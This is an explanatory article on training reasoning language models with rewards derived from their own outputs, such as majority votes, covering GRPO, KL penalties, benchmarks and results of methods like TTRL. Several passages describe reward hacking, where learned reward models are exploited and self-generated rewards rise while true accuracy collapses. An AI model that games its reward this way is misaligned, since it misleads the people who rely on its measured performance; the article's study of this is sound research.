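# Training reasoning models on rewards they give themselves, without ground-truth labels

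## How reasoning models are trained with rewards

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate steps before answering. Developers produce this behaviour largely through reinforcement learning. The model answers a question several times, a procedure assigns each answer a number called a reward, and training then adjusts the model's parameters to make highly rewarded answers more likely. The reward normally depends on human work. Either people have judged which of two answers is better, or someone has written down the correct answer and a program checks for a match.

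A line of research that has grown quickly since 2025 uses neither and instead takes rewards from the model's own outputs, for instance from how often repeated answers agree or how concentrated the model's probabilities are. Researchers pursue it partly because they worry that human-made labels will run short. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026), training on self-generated rewards often recovers most of the gain that correct answers would have given, but the same rewards can raise accuracy for a while and then ruin it. Most of the evidence comes from work on mathematics with open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

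Self-generated rewards replace one component of the usual training procedure and leave the rest in place.

### Policy, rollout and final answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To generate a response, the software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the model defines a probability distribution over all possible responses to a question. Researchers call this distribution the policy and write it π(y | x), the probability of response y given question x. Training changes the policy by changing the model's parameters.

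A rollout is one complete response sampled from the policy during training. For a reasoning model, it consists of a chain of reasoning and a final answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) used a template with one pair of tags for the reasoning and another for the answer. On mathematics questions, the model also has to put its result in a fixed format, such as a box, so that a program can find it. Because sampling is random, the same question can lead to different chains and answers, and training depends on those differences.

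### Two usual sources of reward

The older source is preference data, meaning human judgements of which response is better. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), labelers picked the best of four responses, and the researchers fitted a second model, the reward model, to predict such choices. OpenAI scaled the procedure up for its InstructGPT models, which *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes. About 40 contractors first wrote example responses for the model to imitate. They then ranked between four and nine responses to each question. A ranking of nine gives 36 pairs, each with a preferred response and a rejected one. The reward model reads a question and a response and outputs a single score, and its training minimises, averaged over the pairs,

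loss = −log sigmoid(score of preferred − score of rejected).

The sigmoid function turns the difference between two scores into a probability that a labeler would prefer the first response. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 2 gives about 88%. Once fitted, the reward model can score any number of new responses without further human effort. But noise in the human judgements affects its scores, and the contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

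The other source is a gold label, the known correct answer to a question. DeepSeek-AI trained on about 26,000 mathematics questions with reference answers. A program extracted the final answer from each response and gave a reward of 1 if it matched the reference and 0 otherwise. For programming questions, the reward came from running the code against test cases. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Verma (2026), in the practitioner's handbook *What Broke & Why*, contrasts it with preference tuning, which relies on a learned judge instead of a program.

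DeepSeek-AI used programs instead of learned reward models to score answers to reasoning questions, because programs are harder to exploit. It had seen learned reward models lead to reward hacking, in which the reward rises without any improvement in what it is meant to measure. DeepSeek-AI had no program to score answers to general questions about helpfulness and safety, so it used reward models for those. It limited preference-based rewards to the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, again because of concern about hacking.

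Verifiable rewards also have limits. The check covers only the final answer, so a response that reaches the right number through faulty reasoning still gets a reward of 1. DeepSeek-AI left out mathematical proofs because their correctness was too difficult to determine. Matching rules also reject some correct answers in an unexpected form. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey by Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), lists several small verifier models that address this problem.

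### Group-relative policy optimisation

A reward of 1 is more informative on a hard question, where few responses earn it, than on an easy one, where nearly all do. Training algorithms therefore compare each reward with a baseline, an estimate of what the policy would ordinarily earn on that question. The difference between the two is called the advantage. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which was used to train InstructGPT, gets its baseline from an additional model that is usually about as large as the policy and takes up a similar amount of memory.

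*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which most of the work on self-generated rewards also uses. It takes the baseline from other responses to the same question:

1. Sample a group of G responses to one question from the current policy.
2. Score each response, which gives rewards r₁ to r_G.
3. Subtract the group's mean reward from each reward.
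4. Divide each result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards differ.
5. Adjust the parameters so that responses with a positive advantage become more probable and responses with a negative advantage less probable.

Steps 3 and 4 give the advantage of response i:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Suppose a model answers a question eight times and two of the answers are correct. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, about −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the exact values depend on whether the software computes the standard deviation by dividing by G, the number of answers, or by G − 1. Dividing by G − 1 would give +1.62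 and −0.54 here.

Every token in a response receives the same advantage. If a correct response contains a pointless detour, the update makes the detour more likely too, and training distinguishes useful steps from useless ones only by averaging over many responses. GRPO also limits how far a single update can go. It compares each token's probability under the new parameters with its probability when the response was sampled. Once the ratio leaves a narrow band around 1 in the direction the advantage favours, moving it further does not increase the objective. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 responses per question, while DeepSeek-AI used 16 responses to each of 32 questions per step for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model it trained by reinforcement learning alone. Over 10,400 steps, that model's accuracy on a high-school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

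If all eight responses are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The same happens if all eight are right. (The standard deviation is then zero as well, and implementations add a small constant to it to avoid dividing by zero.) Such a group teaches the model nothing. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved a more general statement for rewards of 0 and 1. For each response there is a direction in which the parameters can move to make that response more probable. The GRPO update for one question equals

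σ × (average direction of correct responses − average direction of wrong responses),

where σ is the group's standard deviation, √(k(G − k)) / G for k correct responses out of G. It is largest, at 0.5, when the group splits evenly, and zero when the group is unanimous.

Groups in which every response gets the same reward are common. If the policy answers a question correctly with probability p, a group of G responses has identical rewards with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For a group of eight, this is about 10% if the model solves the question a quarter of the time and 66% if it solves it 5% of the time. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to the measured solve rates of 215,608 problems in the Big-Math collection and found that 44% of groups of eight would provide no training signal. Larger groups help only partly. Wilson and colleagues sampled 16 responses from a 4-billion-parameter model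 for each of 256 questions, and for 92 of the questions all 16 responses still had the same gold reward.

*DAPO* (2025) samples extra questions and discards the unanimous groups, so that every question in a batch contributes to the update. A variant called Dr. GRPO removes the division by the standard deviation, which enlarges the advantages on very easy and very hard questions. With one correct response in eight, for example, the division gives that response an advantage of +2.65, compared with +1.73 in the example above. Dr. GRPO's proponents regard this as a bias. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that without the division, questions with many failures and a few successes count for less, though the model may have the most to learn from them.

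GRPO computes advantages the same way whether the rewards come from a reward model, a gold label or a count of the model's own answers. If a wrong answer receives a reward of 1, the update raises its probability just as it would for a correct one. *DeepSeekMath* identified this as a weakness of existing training algorithms, which "fully TRUST" the reward, and noted that even a carefully annotated set of human labels for reasoning steps contained about 20% errors.

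### The KL penalty and entropy

Many training runs add a term that holds the policy near its starting point. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another and is zero when the two are identical. The training objective subtracts this divergence, multiplied by a coefficient β, so that a change in the policy has to earn enough reward to pay for the distance it covers. The comparison is with a reference policy, usually a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. *DeepSeekMath* estimates the divergence token by token as

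ρ − log ρ − 1,

where ρ is the token's probability under the reference policy divided by its probability under the current one. The estimate is 0 when the two agree and positive otherwise, for example 0.31 when the reference probability is twice the current one.

OpenAI used the penalty in InstructGPT because a reward model only approximates human judgement, and a policy that moves far enough from its starting point can find responses that score well but that people would not like. The penalty slows movement towards correct answers as much as movement towards wrong ones.

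The strength of the KL penalty, β, varies widely between experiments. *DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04. DeepSeek-AI used 0.001 and replaced the reference policy with the latest version of the model every 400 steps. Wilson and colleagues left the penalty out. Results on how long a self-generated reward stays useful are hard to compare without knowing how strong the penalty was.

Entropy describes the spread of the model's own probabilities. At one position in a response it is

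H = −Σ p(v) log p(v),

summed over every token v that could come next. If four tokens are equally likely and all others impossible, the entropy is log 4, or 1.39. If one of the four has 97% of the probability and the rest 1% each, it falls to 0.17. Low entropy therefore means high certainty. Yang and colleagues warn against reading it as a probability of being correct, since a model can be certain and wrong. Researchers watch entropy during training partly because of GRPO's need for variety: when a policy gives the same answer every time, its groups become unanimous and the updates stop.

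### Measures of accuracy

Three measures recur in the experiments, and they can move in different directions.

- **pass@1** is the accuracy of a single sampled response. To reduce noise, researchers usually sample many responses per question and average. DeepSeek-AI took 64 for the smaller tests.
- **pass@k** is the share of questions for which at least one of k samples is correct.
- **maj@k** is the share of questions for which the most frequent answer among k samples is correct. Some papers call it cons@k, for consensus.

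In the group of eight with two correct answers, pass@1 is 25%, and the question counts as solved under pass@8. It also counts as solved under maj@8 if the six wrong answers are all different, since the correct answer then wins with two votes, but not if three of the wrong answers are the same.

A rise in pass@1 with no rise in pass@k suggests that the model has become more reliable on questions it could already solve occasionally. *DeepSeekMath* found a similar pattern in 2024, when reinforcement learning raised maj@k on two sets of mathematics questions but barely changed pass@k. The paper's explanation was that training had made correct responses more likely without improving the model's underlying ability.

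### The benchmarks

Four tests appear in much of this literature. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition-style mathematics problems at five levels of difficulty. The AIME, or American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a harder contest for strong high-school students, and every answer is a whole number. The AMC, or American Mathematics Competitions, are the easier contests through which students qualify for the AIME. GPQA is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology, and researchers mostly use its "Diamond" subset.

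The scores below are pass@1 percentages. Scores for the three small open models, before any training on self-generated rewards, come from *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Scores for the much larger DeepSeek-R1 come from its developer, DeepSeek-AI.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 32.7 | 46.7 | 48.6 | 97.3 |
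| AMC | 28.6 | 35.6 | 23.3 | not reported |
| AIME 2024 | 7.7 | 12.9 | 4.6 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 24.9 | 29.1 | 30.8 | 71.5 |

The conditions differed, since Zuo and colleagues cut responses off at 3,072 tokens and DeepSeek-AI allowed 32,768. Small models' scores on two of the tests also have to be interpreted carefully. Guessing would score 25% on average on GPQA, because each question has four options. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each problem solved adds 3.3 points.

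DeepSeek-R1's scores date from January 2025, and all four tests have since become largely too easy for frontier models. Researchers still use them because models with a few billion parameters have plenty of room to improve on them.

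## The argument for training without labels

The main argument for self-generated rewards is scale. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) draws a comparison with pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. Pretraining needs no annotators, so developers could expand it by adding text and computing power. If rewards needed no annotators either, reinforcement learning might grow in the same way.

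The argument has four premises:

1. Labels are costly, and experts cannot supply them for questions beyond their own ability.
2. Unlabelled questions and interactions arrive without limit.
3. A model's outputs carry information about which of them are correct.
4. Training on that information improves the model instead of entrenching its errors.

If developers had many questions but few labels, they would have a reason to want self-generated rewards. But whether such rewards work depends on what information a model's outputs contain and how training uses it.

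### Where labels are scarce

A gold label can be reused to grade every response to its question, so the expense comes from labeling new questions and from responses that a person has to read. Yang and colleagues point out that human evaluation costs more as chains of reasoning grow longer and models take more steps in each task. Human expertise is also limited. When a task is near the limit of an evaluator's ability, they may need a model's help to find the errors, and for harder tasks it may be impossible to get a reliable label.

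Mathematics and programming are partial exceptions. Finding the integral of a function can be difficult, but a computer can test a proposed answer by evaluating it at a few points. Similarly, test cases can check code, and proof checkers can check formal proofs. He et al. call rewards from such checks external, because they come from a procedure or a body of data outside the model, and call rewards from the model's own outputs and probabilities intrinsic. The checks don't become less reliable as the model improves. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, started with about 100,000 formal proofs and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker.

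External rewards still require some human work because somebody has to write the tests or state the theorem formally. They also don't cover many ordinary mathematics questions. For example, a program usually can't check whether 204 is the right answer to an AIME problem unless somebody has already solved it. Even so, researchers have mostly tested self-generated rewards on mathematics, where other rewards are easiest to get, because they need gold labels to measure whether the method works.

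The shortage is more serious in open-ended work. Yang and colleagues give the examples of creative writing and complex agent tasks, where several outcomes may be acceptable and their quality depends on context or on much later consequences. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones. They cite an experiment in which frontier AI agents carried out open-ended AI research and expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. A lack of good rewards would help explain such a gap, but Kapoor and colleagues do not make that claim, and long, messy tasks are difficult for other reasons too.

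Self-generated rewards are also hardest to apply to open-ended work. Counting votes requires a rule for deciding when two answers are the same. That is simple for numbers, but two good essays on the same question may have almost no sentences in common, and He and colleagues note that many general tasks have no suitable rule.

### Streams of experience

The idea that unlabelled material is unlimited owes much to *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, an essay by the reinforcement-learning researchers Silver and Sutton (2025). They argue that AI is leaving an "era of human data", in which models learn mostly from text and judgements that people have produced. They expect agents in the next era to learn mainly from their own interactions with the world. Such data would keep improving as the agent did, whereas the agent would eventually learn all it could from any fixed collection.

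Silver and Sutton use "stream" to mean a continuous sequence of actions and observations that may last for years. The agent carries information forward and can pursue long-term goals. Their examples include a health assistant that follows a person's sleep and activity for months and adjusts its advice. Most language models handle short exchanges and carry little or nothing from one to the next. For a reasoning model, an unlabelled stream would be a long series of questions and tasks that vary in subject and difficulty, have no answer key and rarely repeat.

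Zuo and colleagues cite Silver and Sutton's essay as motivation for TTRL, their method of training on majority votes, and describe TTRL as a step towards learning from streams of experience. But Silver and Sutton recommend a different kind of reward, one that is "grounded", meaning that it comes from the environment, such as a resting heart rate, an exam result or a measurement of carbon dioxide. They object to human preference data because a rater judges an action before anyone has seen its consequences, so the agent can't discover a good strategy that raters underestimate. A reward based on the model's own opinion has the same defect. Silver and Sutton also warn that an agent trained to imitate human thought, without grounding, would become an "echo chamber" of existing knowledge.

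They also allow people to supply rewards. A user who reports that a cake tasted good is providing a grounded reward, because the user has eaten the cake. In the design they sketch, the user states a goal, such as getting fitter, and the system chooses which measurements to reward. The user's later satisfaction then corrects that choice. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) is closer to this vision than majority voting is. Its method updates a model from its interactions after deployment, without annotations or a numerical reward, but it uses text that the environment returns, so the information still comes from outside the model.

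Experiments on self-generated rewards have mostly used small, fixed sets of questions. Zuo and colleagues made 10 passes over MATH-500, 30 over the AMC questions and 80 over AIME 2024. With 64 responses per vote, the AIME run involved about 154,000 responses to 30 questions. They measured the main scores on the same questions the model had trained on, although the model also improved on other benchmarks. They list learning from continuously arriving data as future work.

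One experiment by He and colleagues suggests that the difference matters. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with majority-vote rewards on sets of between 32 and 16,384 mathematics questions. Every run lasted 600 steps with 32 questions per step, so the model saw each question 600 times in the smallest set, 150 times in a set of 128, and about once in the largest set, which is the closest of these conditions to a stream. The runs with 32 and 128 questions stayed stable. Every run with 512 questions or more collapsed, with the self-generated reward rising while true accuracy fell.

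In the view of He and colleagues, a small set of questions leads the model to memorise a few local facts, while a large one shifts its behaviour everywhere. After 600 steps on 32 questions, the KL divergence from the starting model was only 0.057, and with 512 questions it was about twice that. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of repeating questions from the effect of their variety, but it does show that success on a few dozen questions may not carry over to thousands or to an endless supply.

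Changing subjects adds another difficulty. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), a survey of methods that adapt models while they are in use, notes that this kind of reinforcement learning assumes a single domain. A deployed model, however, might get math problems, then programming tasks, then science questions. The survey calls continual adaptation of language models largely unexplored.

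Hao, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Test-Time Learning with Evolution Strategies*, came closer to testing it. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model without labels for a total of 3,000 steps, first on MATH-500, then on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and finally on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The model's accuracy in mathematics declined after training moved on to the other subjects.

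Hao and colleagues designed a method that slowed the forgetting but did not stop it. In ordinary majority voting, one policy produces both the answers and the pseudo-labels, so any drift in the policy also changes the labels. They instead took a snapshot of the model, made many copies with small random changes to the parameters, and gave each copy one vote. They refreshed the snapshot only at intervals. The "stream" in their experiments was still only three fixed benchmarks in a row.

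### What a model's outputs reveal

A model's outputs plausibly carry information about correctness, because different sound lines of reasoning should lead to the same answer, while mistakes can lead to many different ones. Agreement among answers would then be a sign of correctness. Rewards based on certainty depend on a similar assumption, that a model tends to be more confident when it is right.

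Neither assumption is guaranteed. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the error in a majority vote into two parts. The first is sampling error, which arises because the most frequent answer among only a few responses may not be the one the model favours overall. The second is bias, which occurs when the answer the model favours is wrong. Sampling more responses reduces only the sampling error.

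Suppose a model gives the correct answer 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, and many other answers the remaining 20%. A single response is correct 30% of the time, but the correct answer wins a vote among 64 responses only about 3% of the time, so the extra sampling makes the pseudo-label less accurate.

The model's answers to a second question might have exactly the same distribution, except that the answer it gives 50% of the time is correct. A reward computed only from those answers would be the same for both questions. For this reason, Wang and colleagues say the bias generally can't be identified without external supervision, and they designed their method to limit the effects of sampling error instead. Researchers can still measure how often a model's most common answer is correct by checking a labelled sample. The result holds for that model and kind of question,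 but may be quite different for another.

Even if most majority answers are correct, training on them might not help. A model that answers a question correctly in five responses out of eight could learn to do so in all eight, which would improve pass@1. But if five of the eight responses give the same wrong answer, the model could learn to give that answer every time. The overall effect depends on how many majority answers are right and how many are wrong, and on how an update for one question changes the answers to others.

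The outcome also depends on how the policy changes during training, because the policy produces its own rewards. Zuo and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which a better model produces more accurate votes, and therefore better labels to train on. Hao and colleagues describe a loop in which a model that has drifted towards an error rewards itself for it and drifts further. The same algorithm can produce either loop, so experiments have to establish which one prevails and for how long. He and colleagues expect this to depend on how well the model's confidence matches correctness at the start.

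### Correct answers and what people want

Labels can record what is correct (gold labels) or what people want (preference data). The answer to an algebra problem is the same whoever asks, but what people want can vary from one person to the next and may have little to do with errors.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan. The first recipe may have contained no mistakes, and sampling a thousand more from the model would not reveal what this user eats. Don-Yehiya and colleagues collected critical feedback from real conversations and used a model to classify each piece by whether it should apply to everyone who asked the same question. The model classified 47.9% as applying to everyone. A human reviewer checked 165 of the model's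 classifications and agreed with 86% of them.

The feedback that did apply to everyone was also useful, evidently because users know things about a response that a model does not work out by itself. A large model revising the original responses fixed the user's complaint in 70% of cases without the feedback and 89% with it. A model with 8 billion parameters improved from 26% to 53%. These percentages are approximate, because another model judged whether each complaint had been fixed, and it agreed only weakly with human judges. In a more reliable test, where the researchers had planted the errors themselves and the judging model agreed well with humans, feedback raised the smaller model's success rate from 43% to 78%.

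When two responses give different answers to an algebra problem, at least one is wrong, but two people who prefer different essays may both have good reasons. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) treats the full spread of people's opinions as the prediction target, which a majority vote discards. According to *MS-TTRL* (2026), voting methods have mostly been built for questions with a single solution, and they have problems even with reasoning tasks that have several valid ones.

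A model might still absorb people's preferences from its training text, but the evidence is discouraging even for models that have been trained on human judgements:

- *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested 21 reward models and language-model judges on 1,800 pairs of texts, chosen so that the better one differed in subjective quality and not in objective errors. It reports a drop of 42 percentage points and concludes that preference training mostly teaches models to detect errors. Writing accounts for over 40% of what people use language models for.
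- *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared responses that differed in superficial features and found that preference models went against the human majority 39.4% of the time.
- *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model can reproduce the overall pattern of experts' opinions about code without learning what decides particular cases.

*Right in the Right Way* (2026) notes that training on verifiable rewards, such as matches to gold labels, improves correctness but ignores other qualities of human responses. To address this, it trains a second model to tell the policy's responses from human ones, and rewards the policy for responses that are both correct and hard to distinguish from human ones.

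Success in mathematics is therefore weak evidence that a model can replace preference data. People usually want correct answers, so a more accurate model will satisfy them better in that respect. But agreement is trusted in mathematics because sound reasoning leads to the same answer while mistakes lead to different ones, and this reason doesn't apply to taste or personal circumstances. If a model writes similar poems in response to the same request, the similarity shows what the model tends to write, which may not be what the reader wants. Researchers who have a model judge its own responses need separate evidence that its judgements match people's.

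Yang and colleagues set out a path towards training with less and less supervision, in five levels. The levels differ in how much recurring work people do during training, and range from people judging individual responses to the model, its rewards and its tasks all developing together. Yang and colleagues expect people to still choose the objectives and the safety constraints at every level.

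## Agreement between samples as a reward

The simplest self-generated reward comes from counting answers. A model answers the same question many times, and a program finds the most frequent final answer. Responses that give this answer receive a reward of 1, and all others receive 0.

Votes of this kind had other uses before they served as rewards. Self-consistency, a method from 2022, samples several chains of reasoning and returns the most frequent answer, without changing the model. Later that year, Huang and colleagues used votes to produce training data in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*. They kept the chains that ended in the most frequent answer and fine-tuned the model to imitate them. According to Zuo and colleagues, such self-training can't make a model more accurate than the starting model's votes. Their own method, Test-Time Reinforcement Learning (TTRL), uses the vote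 as a reward and repeats the vote each time a question comes up again in training. "Test-time" means that the model trains on the test questions, without their answers.

### How the vote becomes a reward

For each question, TTRL goes through the following steps:

1. Sample 64 responses from the current policy.
2. Extract the final answer from each response.
3. Take the most frequent answer as the pseudo-label. It needs more votes than any other answer, but not more than half.
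4. Keep 32 of the 64 responses, and give each a reward of 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it does not.
5. Update the policy on these 32 responses with GRPO.
6. When the question comes up again, sample new responses from the updated policy and hold a new vote.

The grading program compares answers with the pseudo-label instead of a gold label. Zuo and colleagues also tried PPO and a third algorithm in place of GRPO on MATH-500, and accuracy followed nearly the same curve with all three.

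Training on only half of the responses saves computation, and voting with all of them makes the result more stable. For questions with two possible answers, Wang and colleagues derive an upper bound on the probability that a vote among m responses misses the model's most likely answer, which may itself be wrong. The bound is exp(−2md²), where d is that answer's probability minus 0.5. If the model gives the answer 70% of the time, the bound is about 28% for 16 responses and 0.6% for 64.

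Implementations also need rules for unreadable answers and ties. If the program cannot find a response's final answer, Wilson and colleagues leave the response out of the vote and give it a reward of 0. They break ties in favour of the answer that appears first in the group, so when a model's answers vary widely, chance can decide which one training reinforces.

The repeated voting in step 6 matters. Wilson and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on majority votes for 20 steps, then labelled its responses both with its own current majority answers and with those of the original model. The fresh labels were correct on 35% of the questions and the old ones on 33%. However, the fresh labels reproduced 98% of the gold-label update, while the old ones reproduced only 63%. The small difference in accuracy can't explain this gap. One possible reason is that an old label often matches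 few of the current model's answers.

### Results on mathematics

Zuo and colleagues trained each model separately on each benchmark. The table shows some of their pass@1 scores in percent, before and after training.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
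| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 6.0 → 13.3 | 19.4 → 31.3 | 43.9 → 61.6 | not reported |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 0.8 → 0.0 | 15.4 → 24.8 | 40.8 → 51.0 | not reported |
| Ministral-8B-Instruct | 1.3 → 3.3 | 19.7 → 28.9 | 52.4 → 57.8 | not reported |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 51.7 → 69.2 | 81.6 → 88.9 | 89.6 → 90.9 | not reported |

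The best-known result is Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gain of 27.3 points on AIME 2024, or about eight more problems out of 30. The result seems to be repeatable. Zuo and colleagues also published scores from three further AIME runs that used greedy decoding, in which the model always chooses the most probable next token. The model solved 13 problems in two of these runs and 14 in the other.

With random sampling, training raised the AIME score of the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 7.7% to 15.8%. With greedy decoding, the model solved 20% of the problems both before and after training, so it became more consistent on this test without improving its greedy score. Its greedy scores did rise on AMC and MATH-500, by 20.5 and 47 points.

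Llama and Mistral models gained less than the Qwen models in most cases, and Mistral-Nemo's already low score on AIME 2024 fell to zero. A Llama model that DeepSeek-AI had trained for long reasoning gained 17.5 points on the same test, so the Llama architecture is apparently not the obstacle.

Other groups have reproduced the overall pattern. In *CoRE*, Mehrish and Vascon (2026) tested majority-vote training on seven models and five benchmarks and found an average gain of 20.4 points. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) used the same 64 votes and 32 training responses. On MATH-500, Qwen3-4B rose from 52.9% to 89.1%, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose only from 77.2% to 81.0%. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct reached 52.1%, well below the 61.6% that Zuo and colleagues reported, and its score on AIME 2025 started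 at zero and did not improve.

Training also helps less on harder questions. Zuo and colleagues split MATH-500 into its five difficulty levels and trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on each level separately. Accuracy rose from 25.9% to 71.2% on the easiest level and from 22.3% to 39.2% on the hardest. They conclude that the model lacked the knowledge to learn from the harder problems.

Response lengths suggest another factor. On the easiest level, the starting model wrote 2,339 tokens on average, close to the 3,072-token cut-off. After training, it wrote 624. Since the starting model also solved only a quarter of these problems, it may have had trouble stopping and stating an answer. Voting could correct this without improving the model's mathematics, and separating the two effects requires control experiments.

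Average accuracy can also rise while accuracy on some questions falls. Lin and colleagues followed individual questions through training on three models. They classed 44.5% as solvable from the start and 21.6% as initially solvable but then answered less accurately. Only 0.7% went from unsolved to solved. The losses were concentrated in the weakest model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, whose accuracy fell on 53.8% of the MATH-500 questions, compared with 0.8% for Qwen3-4B. The Llama model's average still rose because gains on other questions outweighed the losses.

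### Majority votes compared with gold labels

Zuo and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 with the gold labels of the test questions. The resulting accuracy isn't a fair test score, but it gives a plausible upper limit on what training on those questions could achieve. Throughout training, accuracy with majority-vote labels stayed close to accuracy with gold labels. The trained models even surpassed the starting model's majority vote, and explaining this requires an account of how learning carries over from one question to another.

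Wilson and colleagues compared results from several papers by dividing the gain from voting by the gain from gold labels. TTRL scores 109% to 111%, but the comparison favours it because it trained on the test questions, while the gold-label models trained on a separate collection. Six fairer comparisons range from 55% to 100%. The lowest is for the largest model, Qwen3-14B-Base, which rose from about 52% on MATH-500 to 71% with votes and 86.5% with gold labels. This is only one comparison, but it counts against the suggestion by Zuo and colleagues that larger models naturally benefit more because they vote more accurately.

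Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on a separate set of problems and tested it on MATH-500. After 20 steps, training on majority votes had raised the accuracy of single responses by 23.7 points, and training on gold labels had raised it by 26.2. The gap was wider for maj@64, the accuracy of the majority answer among 64 samples, which rose by 2.6 points with votes and 9.9 with gold labels. Training on votes had mostly taught the model to give its majority answer more reliably.

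Majority votes and gold labels can also lead to very different results. In *TRUER*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 40 AMC questions. Given 32 attempts at each question, the model found the correct answer to only half of them after training on majority votes, but to 95% after training on gold labels. The gold-label model had seen the test answers in training, but so had the one that Zuo and colleagues used for comparison. Zuo and colleagues' result on a Qwen model and MATH-500 therefore doesn't show that votes and gold labels are generally interchangeable.

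### Lucky hits

When training on AIME 2024 began, the majority answer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B was correct for only 37% of the questions, yet the model improved a great deal. Zuo and colleagues attribute this partly to "lucky hits". A wrong answer correctly receives a reward of 0 whenever it differs from the majority answer, even if the majority answer is also wrong. They found that 92% of the rewards matched those that gold labels would have given.

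The two percentages measure different things. For M questions with N responses each, He and colleagues define them as

label accuracy = (number of questions with a correct pseudo-label) / M

reward accuracy = (number of responses whose reward equals the gold reward) / (M × N).

If the pseudo-label is correct, all N rewards are correct. If it is wrong, two kinds of response receive the wrong reward: those that match the pseudo-label, which receive 1 instead of 0, and those with the correct answer, which receive 0 instead of 1. Reward accuracy for such a question is therefore

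1 − (share of responses with the majority answer) − (share of responses with the correct answer).

It is high when the votes are scattered and the correct answer is rare. (He and colleagues give the example of a correct minority response that receives 0 and count it as a lucky hit, but this reward is an error.)

Suppose that the correct answer to a question is 72 and a model responds eight times. Four responses say 60, three say 72 and one says 48. The vote makes 60 the pseudo-label, with the following effect on the advantages that GRPO computes:

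| Answer | Responses | Advantage from the vote | Advantage from gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (wrong) | 4 | +1.00 | −0.77 |
| 72 (correct) | 3 | −1.00 | +1.29 |
| 48 (wrong) | 1 | −1.00 | −0.77 |

Only the response with the answer 48 receives the right reward, so reward accuracy is 1/8, or 12.5%. The update makes the wrong answer more likely and the correct one less likely. If this happens repeatedly, 72 may disappear from the samples, and then it can't win a later vote.

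In a second group of eight responses, none is correct. Two give 60 and the other six give six different wrong answers, so 60 again wins the vote. The six rewards of 0 are correct, for a reward accuracy of 75%, but all six are lucky hits. The two responses that give 60 get an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58, so the update makes a wrong answer more likely. With gold labels, all eight rewards would be 0 and the group would have no effect.

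The second kind of group is common on hard questions. Wilson and colleagues compared the updates from votes and gold labels on 256 questions. The vote update was 1.62 times as large as the gold update across all the questions, and 1.14 times as large when they left out questions on which all responses had the same gold reward. The difference must come from groups in which every answer is wrong, because when every answer is correct, the group is unanimous and neither reward produces an update. The extra updates did not push the model in a consistent wrong direction, so many of them may cancel out across questions.

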